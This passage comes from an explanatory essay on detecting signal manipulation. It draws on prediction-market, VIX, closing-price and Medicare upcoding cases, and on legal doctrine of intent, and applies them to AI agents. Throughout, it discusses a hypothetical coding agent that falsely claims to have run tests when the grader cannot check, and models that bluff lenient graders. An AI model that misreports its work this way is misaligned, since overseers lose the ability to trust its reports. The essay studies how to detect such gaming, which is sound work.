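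Investigators can therefore use reversal as supporting evidence, and *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* checks for it alongside bursts of trading. But reversal doesn't establish a motive, since an honest buyer in a hurry can also raise a price that later falls back. It also doesn't mean that a push failed. Rhode and Strumpf put the cost of the October 2004 attack at about $20,000, and it received widespread press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

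A price change can last without reflecting real information. Rasooly and Rozzi's bets contained none, yet more than half of the price gap remained after two months. One of the two explanations in their model is that traders learn from the price. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 40% chance, sees a price of 55%, and gives the price a weight of one fifth. The trader's new estimate is 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 40 = 43%, so a manipulated price has changed an honest opinion. If every trader relied entirely on the price, none of the manipulated price change would reverse.

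The other explanation is that traders have limited money and dislike risk. In the model's basic simulation, 11 traders with widely differing opinions learn nothing from the price, and they still undo only about 40% of a five-point push. With more traders, and so more money to bet against it, more of the push disappears. An investigator who cleared every suspect whose price change lasted would therefore miss manipulation in exactly the kind of small market where it is cheapest. (A grader's mark has no traders to push it back, so the nearest equivalent of a reversal is a lower mark when someone grades the same work again with better evidence.)

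### What the agent believes

Regressions and random pushes estimate *actual malleability*, which is how far the signal moves. An agent chooses when to act based on *believed malleability*, which is how far it expects the signal to move. The timing test examines that choice, so it needs the agent's belief at the time.

Traders on Manifold can know almost exactly how far a bet will immediately move the price, because the site shows them before they place it, but it does not show how long the change will last. TradeSports displayed the fifteen best offers on each side, so traders could work out the likely effect of a large sale. Researchers often know less than the traders did. Ibrahim and Zaki had to estimate price impact on Polymarket from completed trades because, they note, full records of past offers are not public for 2024 and 2025. Such an estimate may also include trades made after the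 suspect's, and so indicate that the market was thin when the suspect could not have known it.

Beliefs about a signal can be badly wrong. On election night in 2000, one of the Iowa contracts paid on the candidate who won the national popular vote, regardless of who became president. When the networks announced that Bush had won the Electoral College, the price of his contract rose to nearly a dollar, although he was on course to lose the popular vote. Rhode and Strumpf conclude that traders had misunderstood the payout rule. An analyst who assumed that the traders knew the rule would have struggled to explain their purchases.

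The same mistake could hide manipulation by the coding agent that falsely claimed to have tested 2 in 100 repairs when it expected an independent log and 38 in 100 when it did not. Suppose the developer attaches a log to half of the repairs without telling the agent, and the agent assumes there will never be one. It would then make false claims about roughly 38 in 100 repairs, with or without a log. Because its behavior would not vary with actual malleability, the developer would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores what the grader can see. If the developer instead tells the agent that there will be no log and attaches one anyway, false claims will not change the mark, but they are still evidence of what the agent was trying to do, provided it believed the developer.

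## False positives: innocent reasons to act when a signal is easy to move

An agent may have honest reasons to act when a signal is easiest to move. A *false positive* is an agent that a test flags as manipulative although it was pursuing its task.

There has been a long dispute over whether traders manipulate the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing over the next 30 days. In 2017 two finance researchers reported that trading surged at the moment that determined the payoff of VIX contracts, and they thought manipulation was the most natural explanation. Cboe, the exchange that runs the index, replied that honest traders would produce the same surge.

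### How the VIX settles

Cboe calculates the VIX from the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A put option pays out if the S&P 500 ends below a chosen level, called the strike, and a call option pays out if the index ends above it. The VIX uses *out-of-the-money* options, which would pay nothing if the S&P 500 stayed where it is. People buy them partly as insurance, so they cost more when investors expect large swings.

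The formula weights each option's price by ΔK/K² and adds up the results, where K is the strike and ΔK is the distance between neighboring strikes. If strikes are equally spaced, a $1 change in the price of a put with a strike of 1,000 counts four times as much as the same change at a strike of 2,000. Where the spacing widens from 5 points to 25, the weight rises about fivefold. Some of the lowest-strike options rarely trade, so a modest order can move their prices.

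VIX futures and options settle in cash. Their final value comes from an auction of S&P 500 options on the morning the VIX contracts expire. According to Cboe, the calculation uses each S&P 500 option's opening price in the auction, or the average of its bid and ask prices if it does not trade.

A trader who holds these contracts can gain by moving the prices that settle them, as in Kumar and Seppi's model. In an example from a University of Texas press release on Newswise, a trader overpays for options in the auction by $1 million. The trader's VIX position is twice as large, so it gains $2 million, for a net profit of $1 million.

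In *Manipulation in the VIX?*, Griffin and Shams (2018) looked for signs of such trading in data from January 2008 to April 2015. Volume in S&P 500 options jumped at settlement, but only in the out-of-the-money options used in the calculation. The jump was larger for options with more influence on the VIX, and this held even where that influence changes abruptly from one strike to the next. A similar European volatility contract, which settles by a different procedure, had no such spike. Shams estimated that the VIX moved by an average of 31 basis points, or 0.31 index points, by the most conservative measure.

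### Replacing an expiring position

Griffin and Shams considered whether honest trading could explain the spikes. Traders who want rarely traded options may save their orders for the auction because they expect other traders then. This *coordinated liquidity trading* would cause a surge in trading at settlement, but it doesn't easily explain why there was no surge in the options that the VIX formula excludes.

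Hedging, which means trading to offset a risk, is harder to dismiss. Suppose a pension fund holds VIX futures as protection against a crash. When the futures expire, the fund can replace them by buying S&P 500 options in the auction. The options that best reproduce a VIX position are those in the VIX formula, in the formula's proportions, so the fund buys the same options as a manipulator would, in the same proportions and at the same time. Its purchases also raise the value of its expiring futures. Cboe relied on this explanation, according to Bloomberg's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* (early 2018).

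The fund and the manipulator differ in the relative size of their two positions. If the fund replaces its futures one for one and overpays for options by $1 million, it gains $1 million on the futures and breaks even. The trader in the press release profits only because its VIX position is twice as large as its options order. Volume data reveal neither position. Even an investigator who could see both might be misled, because a fund that replaced only half of its protection would hold the same positions as the manipulator.

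Griffin and Shams rejected hedging as an explanation after comparing puts with calls and examining both the number of contracts outstanding around the settlement and the European contract. The European comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a trader who replaces expiring futures wants to buy options at the prices that settle the futures. A different settlement procedure would therefore change the timing of these honest trades too.

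The argument intensified after 18 April 2018, when the VIX settled about 13% above its level minutes earlier. In a letter to customers, which appears in the online forum thread *VIX manipulation*, Cboe disclosed that one participant had submitted orders to buy about 212,000 S&P 500 options across a wide range of strikes, more than the roughly 135,000 traded in an average settlement auction in 2017. Cboe's president blamed a shortage of other traders and called the episode "a liquidity challenge and nothing more", according to Bloomberg's *VIX Quirk Caused by Liquidity Shortage, Not Rigging, Cboe Says* (2018).

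A shortage of other traders explains how one order could move the price so far, but not why a trader placed it. In BloombergQuint's *Does the VIX Need Fixing?* (2018), academic critics asked whether that trader also held a large position in VIX contracts, and how much it had made. They pointed out that Cboe could release the trades in both markets under anonymous identifiers. Cboe instead overhauled the auction in May to attract more traders, according to BloombergQuint's *VIX Takes Another Ride, This Time With a Lot Less Complaining*.

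### Trading patterns and index levels

Another group of economists tested whether the VIX had been at the wrong level. They used a regression to predict it from the recent volatility and returns of the S&P 500, taking the previous day's figures so that manipulating the VIX could not affect the prediction. They fitted the regression to 1998–2007, before the alleged manipulation, and applied it to the period from 2008 to April 2018. Apart from the last quarter of 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, the prediction errors were no larger in the later period.

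They also looked at 234 days when VIX contracts expired. The closing level was unusual on 11 of them, or 4.7%, compared with the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce. With the settlement values from the auction, the share was 4.3%. They concluded that neither the index nor the settlement values had been artificial.

This regression would miss most pushes of the size Griffin and Shams reported. It explains about 74% of the variation in the VIX, so its typical error is about half the size of the index's ordinary swings (the square root of 0.26 is 0.51). If the VIX typically strays 8 points from its average, the typical error is about 4 points. A push of 0.31 points on every expiry day would disappear among errors of that size, though it could be worth a lot to someone with a large position. Even a 13% push on an index at 15 moves it only 2 points.

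Both findings can be true because Griffin and Shams studied which options people traded, while the regression concerned the level the index reached. The economists who ran the regression accepted that the two results did not necessarily conflict, and that finding a brief distortion would require intraday prices.

An unusual settlement value does not prove manipulation. On 20 December 2017 the VIX settled at 8.75, 13% below the previous evening's close of 10.03. Traders interviewed by Bloomberg pointed out that the next 30 days included Christmas, New Year and Martin Luther King Day, when demand for options tends to fall. Cboe added that the settlement value uses actual trades, many of which took place at buyers' prices that morning, while the ordinary VIX uses the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices.

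### Investor data and the courts

Leininger's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Derivatives Markets* (2024), came closer to connecting the trades with the people who gained from them. It uses exchange data from 2011 to 2018 that separate trading by class of investor. Harbourfront Technologies' *VIX Manipulation* (2024) quotes the main results. Customers (hedge funds and money managers) moved auction prices in the direction that paid them, and spread their orders across options in proportion to each option's influence on the VIX. Changes in their positions on the day before expiry also predicted which way auction prices would move. Leininger estimates that settlement deviations distorted the market by $4.7 billion in total and that customers earned $91 million from them.

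These data are more informative than volume alone, but they do not rule out replacement. A fund replacing its futures would also spread its orders according to each option's influence on the price, and would also gain on the futures when its purchases raised that price. The $91 million counts against that explanation only if it exceeds what customers overpaid for their options. Data on a whole class of customers also cannot show that the same customer was active in both markets, since one hedge fund may have bought the options while another held the futures.

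No court has decided whether anyone manipulated the VIX. In 2019 a federal judge dismissed investors' claims against Cboe for lack of evidence that the exchange intended manipulation, according to Courthouse News. Two US regulators had opened investigations by then but announced no findings.

A second set of lawsuits alleged manipulation outside the settlement auctions. In *LJM Partners, Ltd. v. Does*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a trading adviser and an investment trust accused eight firms of flashing quotes for S&P 500 options to raise the VIX during a spike in the index in February 2018. The judge at first refused to reveal the firms' names because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of manipulation (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). A year later the judge ordered Cboe to identify them, according to the adviser's lawyers (Korein Tillery, 2022).

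A court dismissed the suits in September 2023. It found that the adviser had not adequately alleged an injury (court order, PacerMonitor). It also found that the trust had adequately described a manipulative device, but that its claims about intent were defective and it had sued too late. An appeals court upheld the dismissals in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Morgan Stanley, Barclays Duck Appeal Over VIX Manipulation Claim*, 2026) and later refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *7th Circuit Denies Trading Adviser's Request To Rehear CEA Violation Cases*, 2026).

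### Other honest reasons, and how to check them

Hedging can move prices just before a payoff in other markets too. Suppose a dealer has sold call options on 1,000 shares and the share price is slightly above the strike. A few days before expiry the options might still end up worthless, so the dealer limits the risk by holding perhaps 600 shares. In the last hours the options become nearly certain to pay, and the dealer has to buy another 400 shares quickly. *Essays in Financial Intermediation and Climate Economics*, another doctoral thesis, estimates that this kind of hedging shifts derivative payoffs by more than $3 billion a year. Researchers quoted in the trade-press report *‘Witching day’ price spikes point to options market manipulation* studied expiry days from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that only manipulation could explain the prices. Some of the Bitcoin trading around the settlement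 of Polymarket's five-minute contract may also be hedging.

An investigator can check for hedging by looking at all of the trader's positions. The dealer in the example loses on the options when its own purchases raise the share price, so it would have sold shares if it had wanted to manipulate the payoff.

Deadlines cause a similar problem, because people often measure work just when it is due. Fund managers have an incentive to push share prices up on the last day of the month, when their clients see the results, but honest investors also trade more heavily that day. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2007), in *Measuring closing price manipulation*, separated the two effects using stocks that traders had manipulated at month-end. Late trades in those stocks were 44.5% larger than usual. After subtracting the change in other stocks on the same days, they attributed an increase of only 15.5% to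 manipulation.

A coding agent that makes most of its doubtful claims in the last minutes of a run may be running out of time. To test this, a developer can set the same time limit on runs whose reports nobody will grade, or on runs in which the grader can check every claim. If the deadline is the cause, doubtful claims should cluster late in those runs too.

New information may also arrive just as the measurement happens. If a company publishes good news ten minutes before the market closes, honest investors have a reason to buy before the close. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš recommend matching the trades against a record of the news, and Sethi's check for Polymarket includes the same step. The developer of an AI agent can look at what it had learned by the time it acted. A coding agent that announces success at the end of a run may have received its test results a moment earlier.

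Some honest actors are active when a signal is easy to move simply because of their schedules. A trader in Tokyo may deal in American contracts during the Tokyo working day, when most Americans are asleep and the market is thin. Developers may run an agent's longest jobs overnight, when only a lenient automated grader is available. To distinguish these cases from manipulation, an investigator can look at the same hours on days when no payoff depends on the signal. The Tokyo trader should be just as active on those days, while a manipulator should be less active.

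Task difficulty is probably the most troublesome confounder for AI agents. Hard tasks are often also hard to grade, so an agent may make more honest mistakes where the grader is easiest to mislead. Suppose a coding agent misreads its tool output and wrongly reports a successful test on 2% of easy repairs and 20% of hard ones, regardless of what the grader can see. The developer has independent test logs for 90 of 100 easy repairs but only 10 of 100 hard ones.

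| | With a log | Without a log |
|---|---|---|
| Easy repairs | 90, with 1.8 false claims expected | 10, with 0.2 expected |
| Hard repairs | 10, with 2 expected | 90, with 18 expected |
| All repairs | 3.8 false claims per 100 | 18.2 false claims per 100 |

The agent appears to make false claims almost five times as often when the grader cannot check them, but the log has no effect on its behavior. Comparing repairs of similar difficulty removes the difference. This works only if the developer can judge difficulty well, which is one reason to assign the logs at random.

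### Learning from the people who got caught

Another way to reduce false positives is to study known manipulators and look for what sets them apart. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš did this for the closing prices of shares. They searched legal records from the United States and Canada for cases between 1997 and 2006 and found 160 instances of manipulation, each involving one stock on one day, from just six prosecutions. They compared these with 231,896 observations of other stocks on the same exchanges and days.

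Manipulated prices rose by an extra 1.6% to 2.5% near the close and fell back by about as much the next morning. Trading frequency near the close more than tripled, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened. The effect on returns near the close was about twice as large in stocks that traded ten times a day or less (2.18%, against 1.07% in busier ones).

However, the cases offer only mixed evidence that manipulators choose malleable targets. The manipulated stocks traded less easily than the typical stock on the New York and Toronto exchanges, but more easily on the smaller American and TSX Venture exchanges, perhaps because the quietest stocks there were not worth manipulating.

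The researchers combined four measures into an index: the late price rise, the fall the next morning, the frequency of late trading, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. For each measure, they compared the suspicious day with 42 earlier trading days for the same stock. The score is half the difference between the number of earlier days with a lower value and the number with a higher one. If a stock's late price rise exceeded the rise on 40 of the 42 days and fell short of it on the other two, it scores (40 − 2)/2 = 19. They then subtracted the median score of other stocks on the same exchange that day, so that a hectic afternoon across the market would not make every stock look suspicious. A regression weighted the four results and turned them into a number between 0 and 1.

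The index was tested by repeatedly leaving out a manipulated stock and its comparison group, refitting the regression to the rest of the data, and scoring the omitted stocks. With a threshold of 0.78, the index caught about 79% of the manipulated stocks and wrongly flagged 22% of the comparison stocks. Some of those comparison stocks may have been manipulated without anyone being prosecuted, in which case the true error rate is lower.

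An index built from prosecutions may mainly detect the kind of manipulation that regulators already notice. Large price jumps attract attention, so they are likely to be overrepresented. But once regulators catch a trader, they go through the trader's records and find other attempts, including some that failed to raise the price at all. To partly address the bias, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš removed the five largest price rises from each of the six prosecutions, because those were the most likely to have started the investigation. The main effects remained in the other 130 instances.

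But those instances came from traders who got caught. The data would not include anyone who never made a conspicuous trade, or anyone who pushed prices down, since every case involved an attempt to raise them. A developer who trains a detector on agents caught cheating would have the same problem. If those agents were caught because they lied clumsily, the detector may learn to recognize clumsiness.

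### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false positives when manipulation is rare. Suppose 1% of agents manipulate their graders, and a timing test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. A developer who tests 10,000 agents would expect these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative agents | 80 | 20 | 100 |
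| Honest agents | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, or about 14%, are correct. If 20% of the agents were manipulative, 80% of the same test's flags would be correct.

The closing-price index is a more extreme example. Its error rates, applied to Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's own data, imply about 126 correct flags and 51,000 wrong ones, so only about one flag in 400 would point to a prosecuted manipulation. The researchers therefore expect regulators to start with the highest scores and work down as far as resources allow.

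A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. In that case, retesting the 575 flagged agents would flag 64 of the 80 manipulative ones again and about 25 of the 495 honest ones, so 72% of the remaining flags would be correct. But if an honest agent was flagged because its hard tasks were also loosely graded, it would probably be flagged again on similar tasks. The second test should therefore remove the suspected confounder, which here is the link between difficulty and loose grading.

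Nobody knows what share of AI agents would try to move their graders in a given setting, and it is unclear whether to count runs or models. Ten thousand traders each decide whether to break the law, but if training has taught a model to bluff lenient graders, most of its 10,000 runs may share that habit. In that case the developer is testing one agent many times, which gives much clearer evidence about that agent but little about how common the habit is among other models.

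Testing many agents or many measurement windows also produces false positives by chance. If a test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest agent in any one window, and the windows are independent, an agent tested in 20 windows has a 64% chance of at least one false flag. A developer who tests 100 honest agents in 20 windows each should expect 100 false flags. The 11 unusual expiry days in the VIX regression were unremarkable because chance alone would produce about 12 in 234.

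The problem is easier to overlook when an investigator starts from a striking event. The December 2017 settlement had the largest discount in 11 years, but in any 11 years some settlement has to have the largest. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the windows and the threshold before they look at the results.

Developers can also demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. A simple rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 2,000 tests, a 5% limit on the chance of any false flag becomes 0.0025% for each test. The coding agent that made 2 false claims in 100 repairs with a log and 38 in 100 without one would still fail easily. An agent with 5 and 13 would narrowly fail a single test at the 5% level but pass under the stricter rule. If its true rates were 5% and 13%, the developer would need about 460 repairs in each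 condition for a difference of that size to meet the stricter standard.

More repairs and stricter thresholds protect only against false positives caused by chance. An agent that made more honest mistakes on hard repairs would look more suspicious with every repair the developer added, until the developer compared tasks of equal difficulty.

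## From a pattern to an intent

Suppose a developer has controlled for the innocent explanations by making the repairs equally hard in both conditions and randomly choosing which ones come with a log. The coding agent still makes 2 false claims in 100 with a log and 38 in 100 without one. The developer now knows that the prospect of a log changes what the agent claims, but not whether the agent meant to mislead the grader or how readily it would do so elsewhere.

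### Measuring reluctance

Auditors of Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over, have a similar problem. The government pays private insurers according to the diagnoses they report, so an insurer can gain by reporting illnesses its patients do not have. This practice, called upcoding, costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) asked what an auditor could learn from the reports alone.

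In their model, d* is the true share of an insurer's patients who have some illness, and d is the share the insurer reports. The insurer chooses d to maximize

R(d) − λ c(d − d*),

where R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating (the paperwork, or the risk of a penalty), and λ is the insurer's reluctance to exaggerate. The model assumes that all insurers face the same R and the same c. Payment rises with d, at a steady or falling rate. Honest reporting costs nothing, and each further bit of exaggeration costs more than the last. The true share depends only on who the patients are, and any gap between d and d* counts as gaming.

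The auditor sees the reported rate d but not the true rate d*. Suppose an insurer reports that 10% of its patients have diabetes. If all the cases are real, the insurer's reluctance to manipulate, λ, could be arbitrarily large. If all of them are invented, λ takes the lowest value that fits the report, R′(d)/c′(d). Chang and colleagues prove that the report is consistent with every value from that lower bound upward. The auditor could narrow this range only by learning d*, not by collecting more reports of the same kind.

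Their example has two insurers, with R(d) = d and c(x) = x², so an insurer with reluctance λ exaggerates by 1/(2λ). The first has a reluctance of 10 and fairly healthy patients, and the second has a reluctance of 30 and sicker patients. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to each insurer with the other's patients.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True reluctance, λ | 10 | 30 |
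| True share of patients with the illness | 5% | 12% |
| Share reported | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lower bound on λ | 5 | 3.66 |
| Share it would report for insurer 1's patients | 10% | 6.7% |
| Share it would report for insurer 2's patients | 17% | 13.7% |

An auditor who ranked the insurers by their lower bounds would investigate the second, which exaggerates a third as much as the first. The last two rows give the right order. Chang and colleagues prove that, in their model, if two insurers had the same patients, the one that would report more is always less reluctant to exaggerate. An auditor can't observe what an insurer would have reported for another insurer's patients, but can estimate it from what the insurer reported for similar patients. The estimate is sound only if the records capture everything that links a patient's choice of insurer to the diagnosis, and if any kind of patient might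 have joined any insurer.

Researchers tested this on 20 simulated agents whose levels of reluctance they had chosen. When the agents had very different cases, seven audits guided by the best of these methods caught an average of 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% for a method that looked for unusual records. When the agents had similar cases, looking for unusual records worked slightly better.

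The evidence from real Medicare claims is thin. Chang and colleagues took 37,893 patients, treated each state as one agent, and ranked the states by how readily their doctors and hospitals diagnosed diabetes in 2019 in patients with similar records from 2018. They then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about health care in each state. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved the prevalence of for-profit providers, as expected if profit drives upcoding. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29, with a p-value of 0.036, and the other four were not significant at the 5% level. With 104 unrelated statistics, about five would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The researchers also note that differences in the quality of care could explain the ranking, since a state whose doctors look harder for diabetes will find more of it.

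Unlike the auditor, the coding agent's developer can estimate d*, the agent's honest error rate. When a log makes the mark firm, a false claim earns nothing, so the 2 false claims in 100 are an estimate of that rate. The other 36 false claims are the excess. With the same R and c as in the example, λ would be 1/(2 × 0.36), or about 1.4. This number has no meaning by itself, but the developer could use it to compare this agent with others that faced the same rewards and costs.

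It still would not establish intent, because the model assumes that every agent is weighing gains against costs. If an insurer's billing software ticked the box for diabetes by default, the insurer would get a low λ even though nobody there had decided to exaggerate anything.

### What the law asks for

US courts have had to decide when a trading pattern proves intent. The Commodity Exchange Act prohibits manipulation without defining it. *Revolution in Manipulation Law* (Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein) lists four elements of the traditional case: a manipulative act, an artificial price, proof that the act caused the price, and intent. The intent must be specific. A trader who knows that a large order will move the price has not broken the law unless the trader also meant to make the price artificial.

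Part of the difficulty is the word "artificial". Courts have taken it to mean a price that does not reflect the basic forces of supply and demand, but the judge and scholar Frank Easterbrook objected that nobody can separate real demand from artificial demand. A regulator therefore had to prove that a trader aimed at something that had no clear legal definition.

Innocent people can also end up in the same position as manipulators. A trader may own wheat and many contracts to receive more when the harvest fails. The people who owe the wheat then have to buy it from the trader at whatever price the trader asks. Someone who had planned to corner the market would hold the same wheat and contracts. Courts have treated the two traders differently, based on what they intended.

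Direct evidence of that is scarce. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues note that people in finance have learned to discuss awkward matters on their personal phones. Small manipulations also leave few traces in prices. When they wrote, contracts with a face value of around $400 trillion depended on Libor, an interest rate that banks set by reporting what they would pay to borrow. A shift of 0.3 percentage points would have changed payments by more than $1 trillion a year, so a bank could profit greatly from a false report that was close to an honest one.

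Courts have therefore accepted circumstantial evidence, above all uneconomic trading. The legal scholar Wendy Perdue proposed defining manipulation as conduct that would be irrational if it had no effect on the price. Amaranth's losing sales of gas futures fit that definition, since they made sense only because they lowered the price. A court similarly inferred intent from the unusual way the grain company Cargill closed out its wheat contracts at the end of trading. The CFTC inferred intent from the Japanese company Sumitomo's copper holdings, which had no basis in its commercial needs.

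An ordinary business reason can defeat an inference of manipulative intent. In the *Indiana Farm Bureau* case of 1982, the price of corn jumped by 30% on the last day of trading while a farmers' cooperative was insisting on delivery. The CFTC declined to infer intent because the cooperative had a right to the corn and existing commitments to meet, and nothing showed that it had caused the shortage.

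### The Hunt silver case

In 1979 and early 1980, members of the Hunt family of Texas bought enormous amounts of silver while its price soared. Minpeco, a company that sued them, said they had manipulated the market, while the Hunts said they were investing. The law required specific intent, so both sides had to use the trades to argue what the Hunts intended, as Williams (1995) recounts in *Inferring manipulative intent*.

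The Hunts were active in the silver market almost every day. Everyone assumed that a single overall aim lay behind all this activity, so a few revealing trades could show the purpose of the rest. Minpeco listed "uneconomic acts" that supposedly lost money on their own but helped the scheme. The defense replied that many of these acts had innocent explanations or made economic sense, and pointed to other trades that suited long-term investors. Lawyers and economists on both sides agreed that close study of particular transactions could reveal intent.

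Seven economists testified over two weeks. According to Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, the defense presented a statistical model in which daily changes in the Hunts' positions had no significant effect on the price of silver. Minpeco's experts compared silver with gold, and silver coins with bullion, and found signs of manipulation. The Hunts lost, and the judge had little doubt that they and their allies had caused the price rise.

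Despite the verdict, the method has a weakness. Someone who trades daily for more than a year makes hundreds of transactions, and each side can pick the ones that suit its story. A timing test avoids this if the investigator decides beforehand which moments to compare and counts everything the suspect did in them. But Minpeco could point to losses, which a coding agent's developer can rarely do. The nearest equivalent would be an agent that spent half its time limit polishing a misleading report while knowing that a test was failing.

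### Moving a price toward its true value

In a later case, a court accepted the pattern, and even the wish to influence the price, but still found no manipulation. In 2011 the trading firm DRW held positions whose payments depended on the daily settlement price of a little-traded interest rate contract. Between January and August it submitted more than 2,500 bids for it, most of them during the settlement window, according to Skadden's *Federal District Court Dismisses CFTC Price Manipulation Claims* (2018). None led to a trade, and because nobody else was bidding, DRW's bids essentially set the price. The CFTC regarded the lack of trades as evidence of intent and accused the firm of "shouting into an empty trading pit".

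DRW's conduct is close to what a timing test is meant to detect. DRW acted inside the measurement window, in a market where no one pushed back, and gained when the price rose. But it argued from the beginning that it meant to move the price to its fair value, as Clifford Chance's *US Court Affirms Economic Realism and Rejects CFTC Bid* (2018) reports. The judge ruled in DRW's favor, finding that it honestly wanted to trade at the prices it offered and believed the contract was worth more, according to FinanceFeeds' *NY Court dashes CFTC market manipulation claims against DRW Investments, Donald Wilson*. A&O Shearman adds that two counterparties wound up their positions with DRW on terms that supported its valuation. The judge also rejected the CFTC's argument that a price is artificial whenever someone intended to affect it.

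So a positive timing test can show that someone wanted to move a signal without showing whether they wanted to make it less accurate. A coding agent might always run its tests but stress this in its report only when the grader won't have a log. Its remarks about testing would cluster where the grader is malleable, but they would all be true. The developer should therefore count only false claims. The developer's task is easier than the court's was, because the agent's tool records show whether the tests ran, while the fair value of DRW's contract was a matter of opinion.

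Even a court could struggle to establish manipulation in a market on an election's outcome. Newman (2010), in *Manipulation in Political Prediction Markets*, argues that the concepts of "artificial price" and "specific intent" become incoherent in political prediction markets, and that the CFTC would have to abandon both if it regulated them.

### The Intrade trader

The bettor on Mitt Romney whom the CFTC later mentioned in court is a good test of how much a trading pattern can show about intent when the motive is unknown. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) obtained a record of every trade in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, an exchange based in Ireland. The record covers nearly 300,000 transactions by 6,300 unnamed accounts. One account, which they call Trader B, supplied about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney and lost $6.9 million.

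On the afternoon of election day, somebody on Intrade was offering to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents on the dollar, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71. This was odd, because anyone who leaves such orders open while news is coming in invites better-informed people to trade against them. Obama's price rose on Betfair, a larger exchange, but stayed near 70 on Intrade, because nobody could send money there fast enough to buy everything on offer. The trading record later showed that Trader B had placed the orders, and had spent over $375,000 to hold the price in the 90 minutes from 7:30 p.m. Eastern time. Trader B withdrew at about nine, as the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting. Obama's price on Intrade then jumped to match Betfair's.

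Rothschild and Sethi considered several possible motives. Trader B may simply have expected Romney to win. Someone with that belief should have preferred Betfair, where the same bet was cheaper, but Betfair was difficult and costly for Americans to use. Trader B may also have been hedging. Share prices had moved with George W. Bush's chances in 2004, so a bet on Romney might have offset a position in shares. That link seems to have broken by 2012. When Obama's price dropped from 71 to 66 during the first debate, S&P 500 futures fell slightly, although the earlier pattern implied a rise. This also makes it unlikely that Trader B was trying to raise share prices by raising Romney's price. The researchers could not rule out a hedge against some narrower risk.

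The remaining explanation was political. Making Romney look stronger might have helped the campaign, and $6.9 million is little compared with the $2.6 billion spent on the presidential race. Rothschild and Sethi thought someone had probably tried this, but conceded that the evidence was not conclusive.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Trader B almost always bet in the same direction, but 87% of the accounts in the market always did. The withdrawal at nine fits an attempt to stop Romney's voters from giving up, but the return about an hour later fits less well, since voting had ended in every swing state. By then Trader B was supporting a much lower price for Romney, as someone who stubbornly believed in Romney's chances might also do after bad news. Nobody has found a payoff for Trader B like the side contract on Polymarket, so the pattern is good evidence that this account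 held the price still but only moderate evidence of why.

### Intent without a mind to read

A developer could try to define an AI agent's intent by its behavior, to avoid the question of what goes on inside the agent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that action guaranteed to lead to the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

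In symbols, let π be what the agent does, π′ an alternative, U the agent's utility and Y the outcome. The agent intends Y if, for some available π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed at the value it has under π].

Ward and colleagues add a condition for agents with several reasons for acting. If Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, and would keep the money if giving brought her only one of these benefits, then she intends all three. She does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because the smallest set of outcomes that explains her gift does not include it. Ward and colleagues apply the same rule to circumstances, so an agent intends an outcome only in circumstances where it believes its action makes a difference.

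Using the equation requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utility. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that needs only behavior. It tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always responds optimally to any change in its situation and departs from its alternative only when it gains by doing so. The further a system is from that ideal, the less the second version reveals. Taken literally, this version would attribute intent even to a thermostat, because a thermostat stops heating when something else warms the room.

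For the coding agent, the developer would hold the outcome constant by telling the agent that this repair has already passed, whatever the report says. If false claims fell from 38 in 100 to about 2, the agent had been making them to get the pass. If they stayed near 38, the pass was not a sufficient reason on its own, although it might still have been one of several.

The comparison between repairs with and without a log is slightly different. A log also stops the claim from affecting the mark, but it leaves the mark undecided and creates a document that could contradict the report. An agent that avoided making claims a document could contradict, but didn't care about marks, would produce the same results of 2 and 38. To distinguish this agent from one that wants the mark, the developer would also have to guarantee the pass.

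Ward and colleagues' examples show both the promise and the difficulty of inferring intent from behavior. Other researchers had trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and collects a coin at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running right. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change course for the coin. Both agents collect the coin when it is at the far right, so their difference shows only when the coin is moved.

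The behavioral definition gave a questionable result for GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the French text was for until the user named C-4, or the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. Similarly, when a developer tells a coding agent about a test log, the sentence might remind the agent that the developer cares about testing, and the agent might then make fewer false claims for a reason unrelated to the grader.

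### Where manipulation fits in

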